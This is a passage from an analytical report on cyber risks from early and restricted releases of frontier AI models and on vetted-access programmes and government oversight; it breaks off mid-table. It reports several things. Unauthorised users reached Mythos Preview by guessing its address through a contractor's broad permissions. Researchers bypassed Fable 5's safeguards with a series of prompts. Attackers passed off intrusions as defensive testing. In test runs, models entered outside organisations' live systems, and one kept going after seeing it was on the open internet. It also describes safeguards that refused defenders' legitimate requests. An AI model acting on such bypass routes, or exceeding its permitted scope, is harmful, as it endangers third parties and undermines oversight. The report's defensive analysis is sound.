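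Losses could also grow faster than the number of intrusions, because many victims need outside specialists to recover. Suppose the available specialists can restore ten companies a week. If attackers shut down ten companies, all ten are working again after a week, and together they have lost ten weeks of work. If attackers shut down 100 at once, the last ten wait ten weeks, and the total loss is 550 weeks of work, 55 times as much as in the first case.

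## Why early releases carry particular risks

Attacks are most likely to overwhelm the specialists who repair the damage when attackers have just gained an ability that defenders have not prepared for. Outsiders usually first get access to new abilities through an early release, so previews and betas cause particular concern. That concern rests on several separate claims: defenders have not yet fixed the security flaws the model can find, testers may have underestimated its abilities, its safeguards have faced few real attackers, contractors and partners also handle it, and its secrecy may attract thieves. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of it comes from models that were already generally available.

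### New abilities and unpatched flaws

If a new model can find software flaws that earlier models missed, its first users can exploit those flaws before anyone else knows about them. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could search for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model to a group of large companies and about 40 other organisations.

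Defenders made some use of the time. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. By late May, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws.

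On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the Mythos preview, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with its cyber abilities blocked. Nine weeks was far too short for maintainers to clear the backlog of flaws Anthropic had reported, but attackers would have found even more unpatched flaws if Anthropic had put Mythos on open sale in April. A limited preview gives defenders a head start unless an attacker gets in, but a public beta gives them none, because anyone can sign up on the first day.

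### What testers can miss

Developers rely partly on tests to decide who may use a preview, and tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. AISI's token limit probably caused its tests to underestimate Mythos Preview.

OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August 2026. After internal evaluations of its unreleased Astra model, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI acted as if the model had them, expanding its testing and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The next month, it released GPT-6 Astra with a "Critical" rating. This is evidence that testing can be inconclusive, but not that a company released a model without knowing what it could do.

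Early users can also learn things the developer could not, because they have systems the developer has never seen. US Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the general who leads the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to IBTimes UK, this happened in an authorised exercise on the government's own networks and was not a real breach, as social media posts had suggested. If Warner's account is accurate, Mythos did far better there than in any earlier public test. But the account is second-hand, the NSA has made no official statement, and Warner's remark doesn't show how much people guided the model.

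### Safeguards that few attackers have tried

Once a model is released, outsiders can try ways around its safeguards that the developer's own testers didn't think of. Fable 5 was supposed to pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers reportedly used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks anyway. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with US officials two days after the release.

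Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. The company said it had exposed only minor, known flaws that other models could also find, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. White House adviser David Sacks took it more seriously and said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass. Amazon would not discuss the details, so outsiders have little basis to judge who was right.

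The US government then imposed export controls, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that both returned with additional limits.

Fable 5 was generally available, so the case is evidence about new models, not previews. It could support a longer preview, in which invited testers attack the safeguards while the developer can still change them without cutting off the public. But a preview tests only the safeguards it includes. The Glasswing partners had been using what IBTimes UK called the "unguarded version", presumably because a security team needs a model that will write an exploit. Anthropic would have learned little about the blocks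 in Fable 5 from their two months of work. An intruder who got a partner's access would also have had few blocks to overcome.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum began using it without permission, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which is good evidence that the access was real.

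The forum was a channel on Discord, a chat service, where members hunt for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account. One member evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for another company, and so already had permission to use some of them. Mercor, a startup that helps developers train AI, had recently suffered a data breach that revealed how Anthropic formats its models' online addresses. The group used this information to guess Mythos Preview's address.

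The guess apparently worked because the contractor's permission covered models the job did not require. If Anthropic or the vendor had approved each account only for specific models, knowing the address should not have been enough to gain access.

Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. It had used Mythos Preview regularly, for tasks such as building simple websites, and had avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Its members had an obvious reason to appear harmless, and a demonstration cannot show what they did at other times. Still, the explanation is plausible, since requests for exploits would have been the most likely to attract attention.

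On 22 April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had found no breach beyond that environment and no harm to its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm Bloomberg's account of who got in or how.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome. Inblix's *White House Suspects China-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Powerful AI* says the group lost its access after two weeks, which would be around the time of Bloomberg's report, but Inblix is a weak secondary source. The closest thing to a later finding is in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report says Anthropic found no malicious cyber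 activity on any Mythos model. This is consistent with the group's account, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it recognised.

### Contractors, partners and stolen keys

*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, described Glasswing as managing the risk of misuse by keeping the model in secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls. The Discord case suggests that the controls in at least one such environment were weak.

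*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk rises with the number of partners. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. With the roughly 200 organisations that had joined by late May, it would be 87%.

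People reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a company that evaluated models, and nothing public suggests that the company was a Glasswing partner. Having fewer partners might therefore not have prevented it. Developers use contractors to test models well before release, so some of this risk begins before there are any partners.

An intruder could also steal a partner's access. In a criminal campaign that Anthropic described in September, attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model. For about three weeks, they used one of the keys to access an ordinary Claude model and attack other organisations. A key stolen from a preview partner might give access to the preview.

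AI companies can also expose models by accident. In April 2026, OpenAI's internal model menu briefly went live, and developers used the unreleased GPT-5.5 before it disappeared, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

### Whether secrecy attracts thieves

People were already looking for Mythos before Anthropic announced it. In March 2026, a security lapse exposed a draft announcement in a publicly accessible database, and Fortune was the first to report that the model existed. The lapse didn't expose the model itself, but it made public that Anthropic had a new and powerful one. The Discord group's interest in unreleased models suggests that secrecy attracts some intruders, though this group seems to have wanted the novelty more than the hacking ability.

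Thieves who want lasting use of a model might instead copy its abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The evidence on distillation favours restricted access. Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation attacks by seven Chinese labs since February, all on generally available models, and had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Such a campaign would be conspicuous if the model's only users were 200 known organisations rather than millions of customers.

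One unconfirmed claim is that a more serious intruder reached Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House imposed export controls in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model. He relied on one unnamed person and could not establish which group it was or how it would have gained access. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the export controls.

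Theft of a model's parameters would do more harm than anything described above, but they can be stolen as soon as training ends, so an early release adds to this risk mainly through publicity. In October, researchers at a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers had seen some sales, personnel and IT data but no model parameters. An intruder who got further could have taken an unreleased model as easily as one in preview.

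### Accidents during testing

Models have also unintentionally harmed outside organisations during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six used an environment belonging to Irregular, the security laboratory that later tested Astra for OpenAI. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally.

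Anthropic said the models treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise and kept working on the assigned task. It found no deliberate attempt to escape. In some cases an older model continued even after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the newest model stopped. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that a much wider search identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which the company's models reached the open internet.

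The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and the cases were concentrated at one partner. This should make the cause easier to fix, but it also means one mistake in a shared test environment can affect several models. If the cases had occurred at random, a series of 1,000 tests would have had only about a 4% chance of including one, so testers could easily have missed the problem.

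These incidents suggest that a model can do harm before customers get it. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public would not have protected the three organisations, but properly cutting the test environment off from the internet would have. No malicious user was involved, so vetting the people with access would not have helped either.

### Reasons to worry less about previews

A preview reaches far fewer people than a general release. Suppose one user in 10,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A preview with 5,000 users would contain an average of 0.5 attackers, while a service with 10 million customers would contain 1,000. Each attacker with preview access would have to do 2,000 times as much damage for the two to carry equal risk. Weaker safeguards in the preview could close some of that gap, but probably not all of it, and vetting should make attackers rarer among its users. The calculation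 is less reliable for spies or skilled thieves, who would seek out the preview because it is restricted.

Criminals have also succeeded with models that anyone can use. In every cyber case in Anthropic's September report, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The absence of Mythos is weak evidence because so few people had access to it, but the absence of Fable 5 is more informative because the public had been able to use it for about two months by the end of August. Anthropic attributes this absence partly to its safeguards. Attackers may also have stayed with cheaper models that were good enough, or misused Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

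Companies also gain publicity by calling their products dangerous. In early 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, because it feared a flood of fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full model that November. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* argues that these fears proved well founded. But most of today's AI-written spam comes from much stronger models, so OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading but probably too worried about GPT-2 itself.

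Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had just restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, so Altman was criticising a competitor for something his company was also doing. A warning can help sales and still be true. The claims about Mythos Preview are easier to check than predictions about fake news, and Mozilla's 271 patches are better evidence for them than Anthropic's marketing, because software makers can confirm or reject each flaw.

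Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. In April, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect essential systems, had no access to Mythos Preview, but the Discord group did. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) also reported that the NSA was already using it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, security teams without preview access fell back on Opus 4.8.

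Giving more defenders access to the preview would have solved only part of the problem, because it would have sent even more reports to overloaded open-source maintainers. But that is a poor reason to leave out CISA, which could have used what it learned to decide which systems to protect first.

### Which early releases the argument fits

| Kind of release | Main danger | How well the argument fits |
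|---|---|---|
| Public beta of a model with new hacking abilities | Attackers can sign up at the same time as defenders | Well |
| Limited preview with reduced safeguards | An outsider gets access through a contractor, partner or stolen key | Partly, because there are few users but a leak could be serious |
| Outside testing | The model reaches real systems by accident | Partly, though better isolation would help more than a later release |
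| Beta of a product with no new hacking abilities | Attackers gain little they could not already get | Poorly |

The argument applies best to a public beta, but none of the cases here involved one. Fable 5 comes closest because its safeguards were exposed to the public all at once, though it was a general release. It was risky because it was new and powerful, and calling it a beta would not have changed the risk.

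A limited preview is usually safer than releasing the same model to everyone, provided the developer knows who is using it and can cut them off quickly. The Discord group's access to Mythos Preview is evidence that Anthropic's controls fell short on both points. But a general release would also have given the group access, so the incident does not show that Anthropic should have skipped the preview.

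The label "preview" means least on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw it if someone later finds a dangerous new ability.

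## Staged release, vetted access and government review

OpenAI and Anthropic now release their models' strongest hacking abilities in stages. Each company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, chooses the first users, checks who they are, monitors what they do and admits more people as it gains confidence in its safeguards. Most of these steps are company policy, which the company can change. In June 2026, however, the US government showed that it could force a model off the market within a day.

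### Rating the danger

The levels "High" and "Critical" come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the safeguards it expects to need for more capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* summarizes a "High" model as one that could help with anything from "complex intrusion operations to the development of zero-day exploits". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a "Critical" model as one that can develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or, given only a goal, can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

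The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI must secure a model rated "High" before deploying it, but must have safeguards for a "Critical" model while still developing it. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", it restricted the unfinished model's access to networks and tools and strengthened the protection of its parameters. It also set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to risky actions.

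Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a single threshold called "Cyber Operations". The Frontier Model Forum recorded in February 2026 that this threshold covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. A model that only made skilled hackers much faster could cross it without being "Critical" on OpenAI's scale, because people would still do part of the work.

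Both definitions depend on words that companies can interpret differently, such as "hardened" and "significantly". Meta's lowest cyber threshold is easier for an outsider to check. A model meets it if it can, on its own, take over a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as one that is fully patched and requires multi-factor authentication. An outsider could build such a network and test the model on it. AISI's Zero Energy range was fairly close to this standard, although it lacked recent patches and one set of Windows protections.

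These thresholds also measure what a model can do, not how readily it complies with requests. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, as "High". But OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in a company test of advanced requests, such as ones for exploit chains or ways to bypass a login, Sol completed 1.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. A criminal would get far more help from GPT-5.6-Cyber, so OpenAI could not use the rating alone to decide who should have access to it.

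### Choosing the first users

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing mainly for the software they build or protect. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The company promised participants up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits and said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

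In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare services. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people per organisation admitted, but it favours organisations that are large or widely used.

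OpenAI first gave full use of Astra's cyber abilities to a smaller group of "alpha testers", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the testers. It planned to admit more users once it was confident that the model could help defenders while limiting misuse.

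### Checking identity and purpose

Hand-picking partners does not work for thousands of applicants. In October 2026, Anthropic therefore expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* to three tiers, each with stricter checks than the one below it:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware, responding to intrusions and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, and may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie.
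- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports. Each can have up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** covers offensive tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and allows up to 25 users per organisation.

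Existing Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access. If all roughly 200 organisations used their full allowance, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Defense Access members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer allow them to use long-lived keys. In the criminal campaign Anthropic described in September, attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have ended that access within a week, unless the attackers could also obtain the replacement key.

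OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of its Daybreak security products and has two tiers. Approved individuals and organisations can join Daybreak Blue, but Daybreak Red does not accept individual applications. OpenAI says individuals must verify their identity, have a paid plan and use a physical security key. The key is a small device that confirms their login, so a thief who had only the password could not sign in.

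These checks are better at establishing who applicants are than at predicting what they will do. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also relies on applicants to attest that they have controls such as background checks. An employee of an honest company could still attack someone else's network. Verification makes such misuse easier to trace and gives the employee more to lose, but the developer still has to monitor how people use the model.

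### What approval unlocks

Anthropic controls access to dangerous abilities by putting different safeguards on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which limits risky cyber and biology work, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a less restricted version for vetted organisations. This lets the company sell the model's ordinary abilities widely without training a weaker model. However, if Fable's safeguards fail, its users could gain abilities close to those of Mythos.

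The same applies to Opus 5.5, a generally available model. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. On a test of longer attack scenarios, the scores were 76.3% and 67.6%. These are Anthropic's own figures, but if they are representative, Opus 5.5 can do most of what Mythos 5.2 can, and its safeguards keep ordinary customers from using that ability.

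OpenAI's tiers differ by model as well as by user. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models. According to OpenAI, users need Red for GPT-6.2 Astra, and organisations need Red and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it said it would extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

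| Programme or model | Who can get in | What it unlocks | Records and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic, later about 200 | Mythos Preview, then newer Mythos models | Mythos models now require 30 days of data retention by default |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer | General use, with limits on risky cyber and biology work | Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 |
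| Defense Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Retention required, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Red Team Access | Approved organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attack tests and exploit development | Same as Defense Access |
| Specialized Access | Approved organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Same as Defense Access |
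| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models | Monitoring; approval does not exempt users from data retention |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra models | Same as Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's specialist model for vulnerability research | Access only from approved internet addresses; extra safety processing for projects exempt from retention |

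Blue removes the separate guardrails that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's test the model completed only 2% of the advanced requests with Blue, compared with 1.5% without it. Most of the refusals must therefore have come from the model's own training. A stolen Blue account would be of little extra use for those tasks, whereas a stolen Red account with GPT-5.6-Cyber would be much more dangerous. The test is less informative about everyday defensive work, which OpenAI designed Blue for.

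Google runs a similar programme called Fairwind. Shao reports that it gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails.

### Monitoring and wider access

Anthropic still prohibits all approved members from using its models for extortion, physical damage or mass destruction of data, and can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs records of what people asked and what the model answered to investigate misuse, so it requires members to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organisations for internal work.

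Data retention is a problem for companies whose code or incident records are secret. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the retained data on infrastructure they control, while Anthropic's automated monitoring still checks it. Anthropic would then hold less sensitive data, but it would still depend on the automated checks to detect an attack.

Anthropic has also widened access to what Mythos produces without giving more people the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to use it to scan their own code. Users cannot ask the model to write an exploit, and a person must approve each patch.

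This design suits organisations that want working software and do not need to do security research. It is less useful to a professional tester, who may need to know whether an attacker could combine three apparently harmless flaws. A list of vulnerabilities would also help an attacker, so Anthropic still needs to make sure customers scan only code they own.

Loosening a model's restrictions can also put its user at risk. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misalignment, meaning the model may pursue something its user did not intend. It advises customers to run security work away from live systems and the open internet, and encourages them to turn on a feature that reviews actions requiring extra permissions before the model takes them.

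### Whether the safeguards hold

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic also said that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

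The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported soon after the release is consistent with this result, if Anthropic is right that the bypass was narrow. But thousands of hours of testing by invited experts still cover only a small sample of what the public might try. The result also comes from Anthropic's own account of the tests.

OpenAI also uses outside testers and, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience*, asks them to get past all its defences together, as a determined attacker would. This is a better test than checking each defence separately, because account monitoring may still catch an attacker who gets past the model's refusals.

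Account bans, such as the 832 in Anthropic's study, show that monitoring catches some attackers but not how many it misses. A company may also act too late, as one did in GAO's test of four chatbots. A banned criminal can try again under another name, though this is harder in a programme that checks passports or business registrations.

Attackers have repeatedly claimed to be doing legitimate security work. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude Code tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and Aur0ra told Cursor that its intrusions were a simulation. A model cannot check such a claim from the conversation alone. An access programme can check it against documents and references, which are harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt.

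Safeguards also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead, according to Forlini. This failure is serious because an organisation under attack has little time to apply for an exemption. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had also refused many other defenders' requests at high rates.

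Some false refusals are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests would stop 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, or about 105 legitimate requests for each attack. Vetting helps because it lets a company relax the classifier for people with a good reason to ask for exploits while keeping it strict for everyone else.

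Better models may reduce the conflict between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. That claim covers many subjects and may not hold for cybersecurity, where GPT-6.2 Astra's tighter limits also interfere with permitted work. Outside security, safeguards can lower performance only slightly. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

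### What governments can require

The clearest use of government power so far came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it came from the Department of Commerce and required the company to obtain licences before providing the models to any foreign person.

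The directive concerned foreign access and did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models, including Fable 5, worldwide. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

The government's reasons are less certain. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that the company understood that a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. The separate report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos remains unconfirmed.

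Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the legal process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

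The episode gave developers a reason to learn more about their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in US export controls and said that companies should consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer could comply with a similar order more easily for a vetted programme than for a public chatbot, because it already knows who the programme's members are.

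The Trump administration has also been developing a way to review models before release. It briefed selected companies on a framework in August, according to Axios. The companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would examine the models or what officials hoped to learn. When OpenAI delayed Astra that month, a White House official said the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". At that point, the review plan was still under discussion, and companies had no known duty to wait for approval.

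The European Union has firmer powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to inspect models due for release in the bloc, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The power to inspect does not require every model to be approved before release, so its effect will depend on how often regulators use it. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the EU's Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

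| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding until the government lifted it |
| US framework for review before release | Still in development in August 2026 |
| EU powers over AI models | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to help show that they comply with EU law |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding state law |
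| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | A bill, which would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models |
| Companies' own risk thresholds | Company policy |

A review before release would miss accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too little attention to how organisations contain and use models.

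### Who is left out, and who decides

Critics of selective access say it lets AI companies pick winners among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while their competitors had to use weaker models.

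The best argument for this choice is that fixing widely used software protects people who don't have access. The argument is weaker for security vendors, because their improvements may reach only their own customers. Anthropic could have admitted more vendors, but each would have been another place where access might leak, as happened with Mythos Preview.

Access has since become cheaper and easier to apply for. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once participants' credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68% less. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small testing company may find Red Team Access harder to get, because without a recognised accreditation it needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work.

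Many small hospitals and waterworks have nobody who could use the model even if they were approved for access. They are more likely to benefit from a product that returns finished patches, or from a security company that does the work for them. Anthropic allows approved companies to offer such services, but each one needs separate permission.

Both companies also offer financial help. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, about a third of the maximum it promised Glasswing participants. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access but does not guarantee it.

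Some public agencies, including CISA, did not have access at first. Tech Brew also noted that Anthropic had not published a full list of partners, which made it hard to judge whether its choices were sensible. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access in June. This addresses the broader complaint about leaving out public bodies, but not the specific complaint about CISA.

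Defenders outside the United States also risk losing access to American models. Ten days after Anthropic announced that it was admitting organisations from more than 15 countries, the June directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access in advance. Without such guarantees, a hospital network that builds its defences around a foreign model could lose the model without warning and through no fault of its own.

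The companies' power to judge their own models is harder to defend. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out what to do about "Critical" models. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

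OpenAI can reply that it gave Astra its highest risk rating and delayed the release by several weeks, both of which had commercial costs. This is good evidence that its framework can affect a decision, but it doesn't show whether the company would accept a much longer delay, or whether another developer would rate a similar model the same way. AISI's tests provide some independent evidence, but AISI needs the developer's agreement to run them. EU regulators can inspect a model without that agreement, so they have a better chance of finding a risk that the developer has missed or played down.

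## How long restricted access can delay attackers

Even a well-run access programme can only delay attackers, because those it turns away can get similar abilities elsewhere. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months. The value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before it ends.

### Routes around a refusal

A criminal who cannot get a restricted model can wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. This route is the best documented because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it.

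A rival developer can also use distillation, training its own model on a closed model's answers. Safeguards that block requests for exploits also keep exploits out of the answers the rival collects. But the rival can still collect ordinary programming answers, and models that get better at programming also seem to get better at hacking. The campaigns that Anthropic disrupted are evidence that Chinese labs have tried distillation on generally available models. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it to reproduce the hacking skills of a restricted model.

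Attackers can avoid the wait by using stolen or resold accounts. A thief can sell an API key, or a reseller can open accounts and pass on requests from customers the developer would have refused. The developer then sees the reseller's account but not the customer behind it. Attackers have reached ordinary Claude models through a proxy service and with a stolen key. In the best-documented case of outsiders using a restricted model, the Discord group that found Mythos Preview apparently did not pay for access. A regular trade in vetted accounts is therefore still a fear rather than an established practice, and buyers would lose access whenever the developer closed the account.

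The most harmful route would be to steal a model's parameters. Assessors reportedly saw a significant risk that state-sponsored hackers would steal parameters from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no such theft has become public. A state that succeeded might also keep the model secret rather than share it with criminals.

### Measuring the gap

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long attackers would have to wait for an open-weight model that performs as well as a closed one. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on cyber ranges including The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network. It then paired each with a closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

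| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
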